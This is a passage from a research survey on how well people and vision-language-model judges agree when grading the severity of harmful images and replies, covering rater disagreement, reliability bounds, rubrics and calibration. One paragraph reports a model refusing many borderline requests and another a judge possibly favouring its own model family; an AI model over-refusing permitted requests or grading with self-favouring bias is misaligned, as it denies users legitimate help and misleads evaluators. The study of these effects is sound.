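Wang and colleagues then ran a similar test on the 0-to-100 risk scores of a model they had trained. This time five annotators judged each of 600 pairs, and their most common answer was used. When the scores were less than five points apart, people considered the higher-scoring item riskier in only 34.4% of pairs. The figure rose to 86.8% for gaps of 15 to 30 points and 96.6% for gaps of at least 50. Disagreement therefore falls gradually as the gap widens, much as the threshold model predicts.

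An earlier result from LlavaGuard concerns only images, but it measures models rather than people. Its human labels use four ratings, and the middle two, "barely safe" and "moderately unsafe", are on either side of the line between safe and unsafe. Helff and colleagues tested the models with and without these two ratings. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe images and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

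| Model | All four ratings | Only the extreme ratings | Only the middle ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 88.7% | 93.0% | 84.4% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.8% | 93.9% | 87.8% |

The bigger model gets about 6% of the clear images at the extremes wrong and 12% of the ambiguous ones in the middle. Helff and colleagues describe this gap as minimal, but the error rate doubles.

They also suspect that no model could reach 100% on this test, because the human labels contain natural inconsistencies. That is plausible, particularly for the middle ratings, where an annotator may waver between "barely safe" and "moderately unsafe" and whichever they pick becomes the correct answer. But the remaining errors could equally be the models' own. Having a second person label the test images would show how many of the supposed mistakes are on images that people also disagree about.

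### Telling the causes apart

Raters can split between minor and moderate because they perceive the image differently, lack context, come from different cultures, work from unclear rules or have different personal thresholds. The grades often look the same whatever the reason, so to find the cause, a researcher has to change one factor and keep the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that would support it |
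|---|---|---|
| Perception | the same people grade the same images again, without seeing their first answers | they often contradict themselves |
| Missing context | some raters also see the caption or the uncropped image, under the same rules | they agree more than the other raters |
| Culture | groups from different backgrounds get the same images, rules and training | people agree more within groups than between them |
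| Unclear rules | comparable raters use either the old or a clearer definition | those with the clearer definition agree more |
| Personal thresholds | the same pairs of raters grade many images, some of them twice | each rater is consistent, and the same one is usually stricter |

Having raters grade the same picture twice doesn't reveal errors of perception that they repeat. For example, a rater who always mistakes stage blood for real blood will give the picture the same grade both times. Culture and thresholds also overlap, because where a rater grew up can shape her thresholds.

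There is fairly direct evidence that missing context leads raters to disagree. When Dutch police reviewers disagreed, the most common explanation was that only one of them had recognised a known series.

A design in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) could test more systematically whether missing context makes raters disagree. It has 123 sets of four cases. Each set combines two crops of an image with two requests, while the rules stay the same. A tight crop might show only a knife, and a wider one the kitchen around it. In 60 sets, the effect of changing the crop depends on the request. In another 60 it doesn't, and three are unresolved. The sets are meant for testing AI models, and a vote among annotators settles disputed labels. But if separate groups of people graded each crop, researchers could see whether people agreed more on the wider one. If they still disagreed when shown the wider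 crop, the rules or the raters' own thresholds would be more likely causes.

The effect of culture is harder to assess. The DIVE ratings differ between ethnic groups, but demographics explained less than a tenth of the variation in how strict raters were. Wang and colleagues name cultural context as one reason automated judges use different thresholds, though they didn't test it. All of Ford and colleagues' annotators were native speakers of US English, so we can't learn much about culture from their disagreements.

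Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each annotator a general level of strictness, which varied across annotators with a standard deviation of 0.60. Two typical annotators would therefore have thresholds about 0.7 apart. The model also assumes random error in each grade, with a much larger standard deviation of about 1.8. For a reply midway between the two thresholds, the gap would raise the chance of disagreement only from 50% to 51%.

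According to these figures, general strictness hardly matters. The figures are approximate because the fitting procedure didn't fully converge, and they describe trained annotators grading replies. The model also assigns each person a single level of strictness for all topics, so someone who is strict about drugs and lenient about insults would look average, and their stable opinions would count as random error. Crowd raters invited to use their own values may differ more.

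Unclear rules are probably the easiest cause of disagreement to test, because definitions are quick to rewrite. For example, a researcher could expand the BeaverTails-V definition of severe violence to include any threat with a weapon, even if no one is touched. Raters using the new wording should then agree about a picture of a man threatening someone with a gun. They might still split over a hard shove, because the new wording doesn't mention shoving.

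## Vision-language models as judges, compared with human labels

Researchers can treat a VLM judge as one more rater and measure how often its labels match people's. Published results range from almost no agreement to about the level at which trained annotators agree with one another. Agreement depends on the model, what it grades, and how the researchers combined the human labels.

### Setting up and checking a judge

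A judge needs material to grade, a policy, a scale and an answer format. For example, Saffari and Pierri (2026) labelled videos in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* with instructions that define 13 kinds of harm in a sentence each and tell the model to choose "harmful" or "not harmful". The model returns its verdict, a harm category and its reasoning as JSON, a structured format that software can read.

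Graded scales need longer instructions. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study AI-generated images that help people do harm, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. Their judges score each image from 1 to 5 for how fully it carries out a harmful request. The rubric describes every score and settles some borderline cases. For example, an image can't score higher than 4 if a substantial part of the harmful text is illegible. The judges must cite visible evidence and may not use the prompt to fill in what the image lacks.

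To validate a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same items without seeing the judge's answers. They then combine the human grades into a reference, usually a majority vote, an average or a label agreed in discussion. Comparing a judge's score directly with human agreement is therefore risky, because the score measures how well the judge matches several people combined, while human agreement usually measures how well one person matches another.

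### Images alone

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (November 2026) reports the closest thing to a recent test on severity tiers, though it is small. Twenty volunteers and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, sorted AI-generated images into four classes, including "safe" and "partial". The model chose the same class as the majority for 62.2% of 328 images. When the researchers merged "safe" and "partial", agreement rose to 82.6%.

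More than half of the mismatches were therefore between those two classes. The model would make a passable filter for clear violations, but it can't reliably distinguish harmless images from slightly harmful ones. The reference labels may account for some of the mismatches. Each image received only about four votes, so a single vote must have decided some of the majority labels.

*ShieldCLIP* (2026) found similar agreement on safe/unsafe labels, with automatic labels matching the majority label from three people on 81% of 1,000 generated images. The researchers sampled equal numbers from four combinations of safe and unsafe images and captions. If the automatic labels define those combinations, half of the images were labelled unsafe, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is about 0.62.

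In VLSU, models also graded the images without their text as safe, borderline or unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 67.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Only one researcher had graded each image, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches were the model's mistakes and how many were the researcher's.

### Images with text

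In the main VLSU test, models grade an image and its text together. Palaskar and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. In the three-way test that compared different prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, with an F1 of 65.3. Palaskar and colleagues contrast this with a human score of 91.0.

The human score is too high because each person's vote counted toward the majority they were compared with. Suppose three people label images safe or unsafe by tossing coins. They are unanimous a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of the three are in the majority, so each person matches the majority 75% of the time. A model that tossed a coin would match it only 50% of the time. A fairer test would compare each person with only the other graders.

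The human F1 of 91.0 also seems to come from an easier test. Palaskar and colleagues list it with results for a two-way version, which counts borderline pairs as safe. Human accuracy in that version was 94.3%, and a gap of that size between accuracy and F1 is expected when about a third of the pairs are unsafe. In the three-way test, by contrast, the better models' accuracy and F1 are almost identical. The best models in the two-way test, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 74.6, so the gap between people and models on the same test is probably about 16 points rather than 26. It would be smaller still without the advantage people get from their own votes.

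Even so, ambiguous cases don't explain all of the models' mistakes. Five models graded about 90% of pairs correctly when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When a safe image and a safe text combined into something unsafe, they got only 20% to 55% right, although human graders agreed in 82.5% of comparisons on those pairs. In 34% of all the errors on pairs, the model had graded the image and the text correctly on their own but misjudged what they meant together.

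In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues compared the majority vote of their policy raters with the labels of two guard models, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three agreed that 51% of the prompt-image pairs were safe, but agreed that only 9% were unsafe. The second figure could not have exceeded 24%, because the policy raters called only 24% of the pairs unsafe, compared with 34% for LlavaGuard and 25% for ShieldGemma. If the three had assigned labels independently at those rates, they would have agreed on "safe" for 38% of pairs and on "unsafe" for 2%. Actual agreement was higher, but of the pairs the policy raters called unsafe, only about 37% were also called unsafe by both models.

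They agreed least about bias. All three flagged 51 of the 300 sexually explicit pairs but only 16 of the 450 bias pairs. The crowd raters saw harm in many of the bias pairs that all three passed, so agreement among the guards and the policy raters is poor evidence that a bias pair is harmless.

Rastogi and colleagues also had a small version of Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, answer the same questions as the crowd. Its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.02 with people's, on a rank correlation scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. Tau rose to 0.23 when the prompt described the gender, age and ethnicity of the person the model should represent.

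The rise in tau from 0.02 to 0.23 is weak evidence that the model had learned how different groups see harm, because the improvement was about the same for every group and the groups' ratings differ too little to explain it. Perhaps being told to play a particular person changed how the model used the scale. Giving the model the wrong demographic details would test this. If tau stayed near 0.23, the details themselves would hardly matter.

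Zhu and colleagues found by far the best agreement on graded scores, using the newest judges in these comparisons. They compared the average scores of GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 with the average scores of three people on 300 images. On three five-point scales, two of them about harm, the rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94, and the averages differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points.

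Several features of the test made agreement easier. Averaging reduces random error in both the human and model scores, and the researchers chose images from across the whole range of scores. The judges also received the original request and labels naming the kind of harm it involved, so they didn't have to work out what was wrong with the picture.

More importantly, the scales measure how completely an image carries out a harmful request and how usable the result is, not how severe the harm is. So a flawless forged bus pass could score 5 and a partly illegible guide to making poison 3. The test is good evidence that current models can apply a detailed five-point rubric much as people do, but it doesn't show that they would agree with people about minor and moderate harm.

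### Replies

Grading a reply differs from grading an image because much of the evidence is in the text. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test on 400 replies to prompts that combined an image with text. Two native speakers graded each reply from 1 to 5, and a third settled disagreements. The first two graders had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.68. Two model judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, had kappas of only 0.20 to 0.30 with the human grades. Giving the judges a reference answer, a good reply prepared by people, raised the kappas to between 0.45 and 0.55.

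Only the bottom two steps of this scale involve harm. The other three separate useful safe replies from useless ones, so a judge can disagree with people by misjudging helpfulness. But the safe/unsafe results show that the judges also missed harm. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of unsafe replies that the judge caught. Both judges also received the image.

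| Judge | Reference answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 58% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | no | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 30% | 70% |

With a reference answer, GPT-4o caught most of the unsafe replies, but seven in ten of its flags were wrong. It began penalising short safe replies, such as a bare "no", because they were so unlike the detailed reference answer. These rates are imprecise because people judged only roughly 40 replies, or about 11%, to be unsafe.

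A much smaller English test found closer agreement. *Reading Scene States* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with three people on whether 50 replies fulfilled a harmful request. The model's kappa with the majority label was 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 among the three people. The model and the majority disagreed on four replies. The majority counted 40 successful attacks and the model 36, so all four must have been attacks that only the majority counted as successful.

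*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports the highest agreement, a kappa of 0.89, but for labels given to replies, not for the severity of harm in images. The judge, GPT-5.4, sorted replies into four classes: two kinds of safe answer, a warning and a refusal. Instead of the image, it received the correct decision for each case and a written account of the evidence in the picture and the text. Human annotators checked 200 records without seeing the judge's decisions.

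The result validates GPT-5.4 for grading replies against an answer key. It can tell whether a reply amounts to a refusal or a warning, much as people can. The test doesn't cover whether GPT-5.4 would notice the danger in a photograph, or whether the key is right. GPT-5.4 also helped write the key, including the descriptions of the visual evidence. If it mistook a toy gun for a real one while doing so, the judge couldn't catch the mistake, because it doesn't see the picture.

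### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Saffari and Pierri tested judges on video, using safe/unsafe verdicts without severity tiers. In each of three countries, two native speakers labelled 100 TikTok videos and then settled their disagreements through discussion. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), received eight frames of each video with its caption and a transcript. Its kappa with the agreed labels was 0.42, compared with 0.54 between the annotators before discussion.

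The 0.54 measures how well one annotator agrees with another. Saffari and Pierri treat this human agreement as a ceiling, because a model "cannot agree with the consensus better than the consensus agrees with itself". But a consensus is normally more reliable than either person's label, and a judge's agreement with the consensus can exceed even the consensus's own reliability.

The true limit follows from the model behind the Spearman–Brown formula, in which each rating is the item's real severity plus an independent error, and the mean of k ratings has reliability Rₖ. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the people's, the judge and the mean can only vary together because both follow the real severity. Dividing their covariance by their standard deviations gives

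correlation(judge, mean) = correlation(judge, real severity) × √Rₖ

A correlation can't be more than 1, so the judge's correlation with the mean can't be more than √Rₖ. Two individual raters correlate with each other at R₁, which is lower than √R₁ unless they agree perfectly. With R₁ = 0.54, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.73 with one person and at 0.84 with the average of two. Such a judge can match a person better than another person can because only one side of the comparison contains human error.

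Kappa equals a correlation when there are two labels and both raters use each label at the same rate, so the same reasoning applies roughly to the TikTok audit. The reliability of the labels its annotators settled by discussion is unknown. If discussion were no better than picking one annotator's label at random, a perfect judge would score about 0.73. If discussion resolved every disagreement correctly, a perfect judge would score about 0.96, assuming harmful and harmless videos are equally common. Either way, Gemini's 0.42 is much further below the limit than it is below the annotators' 0.54.

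This affects how to read the differences between countries:

| Country | Kappa between annotators | Judge's kappa with consensus | Judge's kappa as share of annotators' | Judge's kappa as share of square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.42 | 0.29 | 69% | 45% |
| Italy | 0.65 | 0.46 | 71% | 57% |
| Sweden | 0.48 | 0.36 | 74% | 51% |

Saffari and Pierri point out that the shares in the fourth column are nearly constant, and conclude that the judge scored worst in France because the French labels were the least reliable. The shares in the last column vary more, so the judge itself could be worse on French videos. The sample is too small to tell, since the 95% interval for France alone runs from 0.03 to 0.52.

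The judge in *Reading Scene States* slightly exceeded the supposed ceiling, though 50 replies alone are too few to prove much. For ratings of image quality in *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM's rank correlations with people were between 0.57 and 0.70 on criteria such as relevance to the prompt, and some were also higher than the correlations between people.

The bound also implies a minimum level of human agreement. The judges in FVH-Bench correlate at 0.89 with the average of three people, so that average must have a reliability of at least 0.89², or 0.79. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single person's reliability would then be at least 0.56, so people must have agreed fairly well about those images.

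In DIVE, by contrast, even a perfect judge would agree only weakly with single ratings. If the reliability of one rating is 0.24, the highest possible correlation is √0.24, or 0.49, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.33. Gemma's 0.23 is therefore closer to the maximum than it first appears, but its 0.02 without demographic details is still very low.

All of this assumes that the judge and the raters make unrelated errors. A judge trained on the same raters' labels could learn their mistakes and exceed the bound without being more accurate.

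### Strictness and refusals

A judge can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. In the TikTok audit, Gemini missed 48 videos that people considered harmful and wrongly flagged 24. The judges of Japanese replies also missed most violations when they had no reference answer. In VLSU, however, models tended to call a pair unsafe whenever either part was unsafe, even if the question was plainly educational.

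Uneven strictness can distort comparisons between groups. Researchers who know a judge's precision and recall can estimate the real rate of harm by multiplying the judge's reported rate by precision and dividing by recall. This correction raises the rate by half for French videos, where precision was 0.50 and recall 0.33, and by about a third for Italian videos. For accounts registered as 40-year-olds, the corrected rates are about 49% in France and 38% in Italy, a gap of about 11 percentage points, compared with about four before correction. Each correction is based on fewer than 100 videos, so the true gap remains uncertain.

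Noe and colleagues checked whether judges favour replies from their own family of models. GPT-4o scored GPT-5's replies 0.85 points higher than people did, the largest inflation it gave any model. The researchers call this a clear case of self-enhancement. But the Gemini judge scored the same replies 0.90 points higher than people did. Gemini gave inflated scores to every model, so GPT-4o may still have shown some favouritism, but both judges may instead have been responding to something about GPT-5's style.

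Sometimes a judge returns no grade. Google's safety filter blocked about 1.1% of the inputs in the full TikTok audit. Where Saffari and Pierri could link a block to a search term, the rate was about 4.8% for nudity and close to zero for gambling. Leaving out blocked items makes the most explicit material look rarer than it is. This changed the audit's overall rates by at most one to three percentage points, but the effect could be much larger for a dataset's severe tier, which contains few images and probably receives most of the refusals.

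### Repetition, input and wording

Noe and colleagues ran every judge three times, and its precision, recall and F1 hardly changed, with standard deviations of at most 0.03. These scores can stay stable even when individual labels change, because a judge could flag a different set of replies each time and still make the same number of mistakes. Anyone who wants to use a judge's label for a particular image needs to know how often that label changes between runs.

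Averaging 25 runs of the same model judge removes random variation but leaves every mistake the model makes consistently, so it is no substitute for asking more people.

Changing the form of the input matters more. Saffari and Pierri had Gemini label 5,108 videos twice, once from eight frames with the caption and transcript and once from the full video without the caption. The two sets of labels had a kappa of only 0.61. Gemini flagged 33.6% of the videos when given the full video and 29.7% when given the frames. The text differed as well as the pictures, so it isn't clear which change caused the disagreement.

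Judges can also make mistakes about the image itself. The VLM in *ImagenWorld* was too lenient in scoring unreadable text and badly aligned layouts that people consistently noticed. A judge with this weakness might overrate the harm of a forgery too garbled to fool anyone. Judges that receive only text have a worse problem, because they can't tell whether a reply describes the picture correctly. In the Japanese test, the models being graded had clearly misread the image in 38 replies. People scored 25 of these as safe but useless and nine as unsafe. When Gemini judged without a reference answer, giving it the image raised its F1, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, from 0.64 to 0.68.

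Some changes to a judge's instructions should change its label. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tests judges with five policies that range from permissive to zero tolerance. The most permissive one allows offensive and hateful expression unless it breaks another rule, for instance by threatening somebody. The next one forbids a profile picture with the lightning bolts of the SS, the Nazi paramilitary force, if the user displays them to show allegiance. The correct label for that picture can therefore be safe under the first policy and unsafe under the second. A judge that learned a single policy in training may keep applying it whatever the instructions say. Comparing a judge's labels with human labels is fair only if the people worked from the same policy.

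Splitting a policy into separate conditions can also help a judge apply it, even if the policy stays much the same. Zhu and colleagues used 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful. With a general safety policy, GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of them. The researchers then split the policy into conditions such as whether the image contained relevant content and whether it gave real support for harm, with an exception for harmless contexts. With this version, GPT-5.4 caught 90.8%, and Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 49.8% to 80.4%. Neither model flagged any of 200 harmless images, but those were ordinary guides, notices and similar material, so they hardly test how the models judge borderline images.

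Five dedicated guard models caught between 1.6% and 44% of the same harmful images when given only the image. Most such guards are built to find overtly harmful pictures, and a forged document may not look harmful. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% from the image alone and 43% when it also received the prompt, so results from one task can't be used to judge performance on the other.

In VLSU, step-by-step instructions raised GPT-4o's F1 on pairs from 45.8 to 54.4 but changed the scores of the stronger models by about a point or less. Palaskar and colleagues also varied the instructions for models that were answering users rather than grading. Gemini 1.5 refused 62.4% of borderline requests and 90.8% of unsafe ones when the instruction stressed harmlessness, but only 10.4% and 53.9% when it stressed helpfulness. The wording changed how readily the model refused both kinds of request but didn't make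 it better at telling them apart.

### Mistakes that models share

Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. In the TikTok audit, several models from different companies showed moderate to substantial agreement with one another when they received only the caption and transcript. None of the models agreed well with the human annotators, who had watched the videos. The models were probably responding to the same words and had no access to what was on screen.

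For this reason, a panel of three models isn't equivalent to three independent raters. If each model is wrong on 15% of images, a majority vote will be wrong on about 6% if their errors are independent, but still on 15% if they all fail on the same images. Using models from different companies may help, but the audit suggests it doesn't guarantee independence.

Shared mistakes matter most when researchers use agreement between models to decide which labels to keep. For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues kept only images that GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o gave the same label. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

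Filtering like this also removes difficult images, even if the two judges' errors are independent. Suppose 80% of the images in a collection are clearly safe or unsafe, and each judge labels 98% of them correctly. The other 20% are near the boundary, and each judge labels 60% of them correctly.

| | Clear images | Boundary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original collection | 80% | 20% | 100% |
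| One judge's label is correct | 98% | 60% | 90% |
| The two judges agree | 96% | 52% | 87% |
| Share of the filtered collection | 88% | 12% | 100% |
| The filtered label is correct | almost 100% | 69% | 96% |

The filter raises overall label accuracy from 90% to 96%. Part of the gain is real, because requiring agreement removes some wrong labels. But the share of boundary images falls from 20% to 12%, and nearly a third of the remaining ones are labeled wrong. With five levels instead of two labels, judges have more ways to disagree about a borderline image, so the filter would probably discard even more of them.

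In DIVE, keeping only the pairs on which the policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma agreed would leave about 600 of the 1,000 pairs. The share labelled unsafe would fall from 24% under the policy raters alone to 15%. Of the 450 bias pairs, 323 would remain, with only 16 of them labelled unsafe.

Human reviewers checked 4,500 items in SafeAtlas-VL, including images, requests and replies, and considered 94.3% of them correct. That figure is useful to somebody training a model on the data, but it doesn't estimate how accurately GPT-5.4 or GPT-4o would label an unfiltered collection, because the reviewers saw only items that had passed the filter. The dataset's separate test set has the same limitation, since Wang and colleagues built it with the same procedure. Its 1,000 image examples should include none on which the two judges disagreed, so a new judge could score very well on it and still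 do poorly on the pictures that a moderation team finds hardest.

Researchers can use disagreement between models to find ambiguous pictures instead of discarding them. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which tests moderation of images with text, each case received four provisional judgements made with help from VLMs. Cases that split two to two went to experts, who identified the competing readings of the policy and then either settled the label or removed the case. Publishing the removed cases would show which parts of the policy the experts couldn't settle.

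## Instructions, training and comparison tasks that raise agreement

Teams can raise agreement on severity labels by rewriting the rules, training raters together, or asking people to compare images instead of grading them one at a time. Researchers have rarely tried two of these procedures on the same harmful images. The best controlled comparison uses medical photographs, and most of the evidence on training comes from text.

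### Questions a rater can check against the picture

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, cites an analysis of instructions for human raters in language research. The analysis found that 77% of the instructions had at least one of eight recurring flaws, which include unclear rating scales and missing rules for edge cases. Fixing these flaws before rater training starts takes less work than discovering them after experts have labelled hundreds of items.

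One fix is to replace a vague rule with yes-or-no questions about what is visible. For violence in BeaverTails-V, a team could separate minor from moderate like this:

| Question | Grade if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does anyone hit, kick, push, grab or hold down another person? | moderate |
| Does anyone point or swing a weapon at another person? | moderate |
| Does anyone raise a fist or make another threatening gesture? | minor |

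The rater works down a list of yes-or-no questions and stops at the first yes. Further questions, such as ones about wounds, would identify the severe images. Raters no longer have to decide how serious the scene is, so their personal thresholds matter less.

Under the new rule, raters no longer judge danger or purpose. A shove in a playground gets the same grade as a shove towards an oncoming train. Sparring in a boxing gym counts as moderate violence, while a noose left on a family's doorstep doesn't count as violence at all, because nobody else is in the picture. The team could add an exception for sport and play, but raters would then have to judge whether people are playing, and a photograph may not show that.

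Asking separate questions instead of requesting a single grade also helps when raters mean different things by severity. For a blurred news photograph of a man lying in the road, a team could ask raters what has happened to him, how clearly the picture shows it, whether the picture seems to celebrate the event, and whether a caption could change their answers. A written formula would then turn the answers into a severity tier. If two raters disagreed, the team could see which answer caused the disagreement.

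In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) asked annotators separate questions about suicide memes, most of which combine a picture with text. Annotators graded severity on a six-step scale adapted from a clinical one, from "none" through wishes, thoughts, plans and attempts to death. They also recorded whether a meme showed a suicide method in a realistic or a stylised way, and whether understanding the meme required outside knowledge. Kappa was 0.65 for severity and 0.58 for outside knowledge. Raw agreement on outside knowledge was 92%, and its kappa was low partly because only about one meme in eight required it.

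Before grading the harm of a text prompt, annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) wrote one sentence about what the prompt's author was trying to achieve. Kappa for safe versus harmful was 0.55, on prompts chosen because an automated classifier was unsure about them. In *RuleSafe-VL*, experts filled in a worksheet for images with text. They wrote down the visible evidence, then marked which policy conditions it met, before judging whether the policy settled the case.

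All three procedures are sensible, but none of the researchers had people label the same items without the extra steps, so their effect on human agreement is unknown. The closest controlled evidence comes from models. When Zhu and colleagues split a policy into separate conditions, GPT-5.4 caught many more harmful images but needed an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one. Better detection by a model doesn't establish that two people would agree more often.

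### Reference images for each tier

Reference images show raters where a severity tier begins. They are meant to reduce differences in thresholds, since raters given only a word like "moderate" each imagine their own example. Images just above and just below a boundary should help most, because raters seldom need help with typical cases.

To assess retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, doctors grade the blood vessels in a photograph of the retina as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus". The published definition of plus has long referred to a standard photograph, but *Expert Diagnosis of Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016) describes agreement between experts as limited and suggests that they may depart from the definition. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues asked eight specialists, each with more than ten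 years' experience, to grade such photographs. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.30. Each specialist was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, as if they had their own cut points between grades. One standard photograph was evidently not enough to align them, although nobody measured their agreement without it.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of examples more cleanly, but on models rather than people. Each model graded the severity of 208 memes from written definitions, then again after seeing six labelled memes that covered all the tiers. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 rose from 66.1 to 71.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 42.0 to 52.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score hardly changed, and Llama 3.2's fell. The researchers picked the examples at random, so memes chosen to mark the boundaries between tiers might have helped more.

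### Calibration rounds

In a calibration round, raters grade the same small batch independently, then discuss their disagreements and revise the rules. The process can correct misreadings of a policy and bring their thresholds closer together.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of replies from AI tutors, describes a typical procedure. Annotators studied a clearly safe, a clearly unsafe and a borderline example for each kind of risk. They then labelled a pilot batch and discussed it, and could start the main task only if they matched at least 80% of the reference labels. The pilot batch for crowd raters had only 15 items, so the entry test was fairly weak. A rater who would match the reference 70% of the time in the long run has about a 30% chance of passing, which takes at least 12 matches out of 15.

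FigSIM is the closest example to graded harm in images. Four annotators labelled two pilot rounds of 50 memes and met regularly to settle disagreements and refine the scheme. After a calibration batch of another 50, two of them, one from psychology and one from computing, independently labelled the remaining 900. Their raw agreement on those 900 was 72%, with a kappa of 0.65. Chen and colleagues were right to leave the practice batches out of these figures, because the annotators had discussed those memes. But the paper gives no separate agreement figure for the practice batches, so readers can't tell how much, if at all, calibration helped.

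The kappa is also unweighted, although the six steps are ordered. The scale grades how far the suicidal thoughts or acts in a meme have progressed, so even high agreement wouldn't make it a measure of harm to viewers. For example, a meme that mentions a past attempt could be less dangerous to see than one that recommends a method.

Studies of text do report agreement during training, and it sometimes rises a lot. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted statements from supportive conversations into nine categories. Kappa rose from 0.426 in the second practice round to 0.667 in the fourth. It was 0.639 in the full annotation, so the gain seems to have lasted. However, the second round was a low point after a change of procedure, which makes the rise look bigger. In the full annotation, software also suggested labels in advance, and two people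 who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives a smaller estimate, based on recordings of AI agents at work. Two annotators answered a yes-or-no question about 120 recordings, met once to discuss the criteria, and answered it again for the same 120. Raw agreement rose from 65.0% (78 recordings) to 74.2% (89 recordings), but kappa was still only 0.306. The researchers had fixed this procedure in advance and didn't repeat the meetings until agreement was high enough, which makes the modest result more believable. The gain may partly reflect memory, because the annotators had seen every recording before.

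### Where the extra agreement comes from

Agreement can rise because the written rules are clearer, because a particular group of annotators has discussed the task, or because hard items have been removed. Only clearer rules are likely to help another team that uses the guidelines later.

To separate the effect of written rules from that of discussion, a researcher can give the finished guidelines to people who weren't in the meetings. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) came close to this with Chinese policy documents. Two new annotators received a training guide and 90 worked examples with written reasons. On 30 difficult pairs of documents, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.519, almost the same as the 0.527 that an earlier pair of experts had reached on other documents. Raters can therefore learn much of what they need from written material, although with only 30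 pairs, the 95% interval for the new annotators' kappa runs from about 0.28 to 0.76.

The same two annotators barely agreed with the dataset's original labels, with kappas of 0.04 and 0.01, because the original annotators had worked from a looser instruction about when two documents were related. Chang and colleagues had also chosen more than half of the test cases because the old and new rules were known to conflict on them, so the mismatch would be smaller on ordinary documents. Even so, calibration training can lead raters to agree on a new boundary, and someone other than the raters has to decide whether it is the right one.

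Discussion may also teach annotators things that nobody writes down. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), a study in which people labeled emotions in recorded speech, skipped the calibration workshop for part of its data. One new annotator reported relying 90% on the guidelines and 10% on perception, while experienced colleagues listened for changes in each speaker's usual manner. The study concluded that workshops build shared intuitions, but its evidence for this is written comments from four people. If the same is true of images, a team could agree closely on what looks "moderate" and be unable to explain its standard to anyone else.

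Narrowing the task also raises agreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.018 in the first practice set to 0.454 in the third. The sharpest increase came when, on top of the practice and revised guidelines, the researchers restricted which unstated content counted. The annotators may have improved, but their task had also become easier.

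Dropping hard items also raises agreement, just as adding easy ones raised kappa in the invented table of 100 images.

### "Unsure" answers and disputed images

An "unsure" option can also raise agreement if researchers leave out every image that somebody marked as unsure, because this removes many of the hardest cases. Researchers can show the effect by reporting how often raters used the option, and agreement with and without those images.

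An "unsure" option is more useful if raters say why they chose it. Those who need information that isn't in the picture need a caption, while those who see everything clearly but are torn between two tiers need a better rule. In *RuleSafe-VL*, a case counts as "underdetermined" only when missing context could change the verdict. Experts then judge it again with a stated audience and purpose, such as children or medical education. The best of ten models reached an F1 of only 64.5 when asked whether a case could be decided from the available evidence.

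Ferrao and colleagues included uncertainty in the scale, with "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" between the two definite answers. Most disagreements were between neighbouring steps. This scale records doubt well, but a dataset that already uses its middle tiers for mild harm would need a separate question about uncertainty.

Adjudication gives every disputed item a final label. In FigSIM, a third annotator who had taken part in the pilots decided whenever the first two disagreed. Raw agreement was 72%, so that person must have decided about 250 of the 900 severity labels. The kappa of 0.65 doesn't measure how reliable those decisions are. Measuring that would require a second adjudicator to settle the same disputes independently. The two adjudicators might well differ, because these memes had already divided two trained annotators.

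Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree cuts the number of severity judgements for FigSIM's 900 memes from 2,700, with three raters on every meme, to about 2,050. If the final label is a majority vote, this doesn't change any labels, since a third vote can't overturn two that match. But nobody re-examines an image that both raters got wrong in the same way. The *RuleSafe-VL* team, which used models for the first round of labels, guarded against this by having experts audit 300 of the cases on which all four model judgements agreed. Teams using human raters could audit a random sample of their unanimous images.

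Extra votes on disputed images distort the spread of opinion in the dataset, because those images have more than two votes while images the raters agreed on have only two. Anyone combining the ratings statistically needs to know which images received extra votes and why.

### Comparing images instead of grading them

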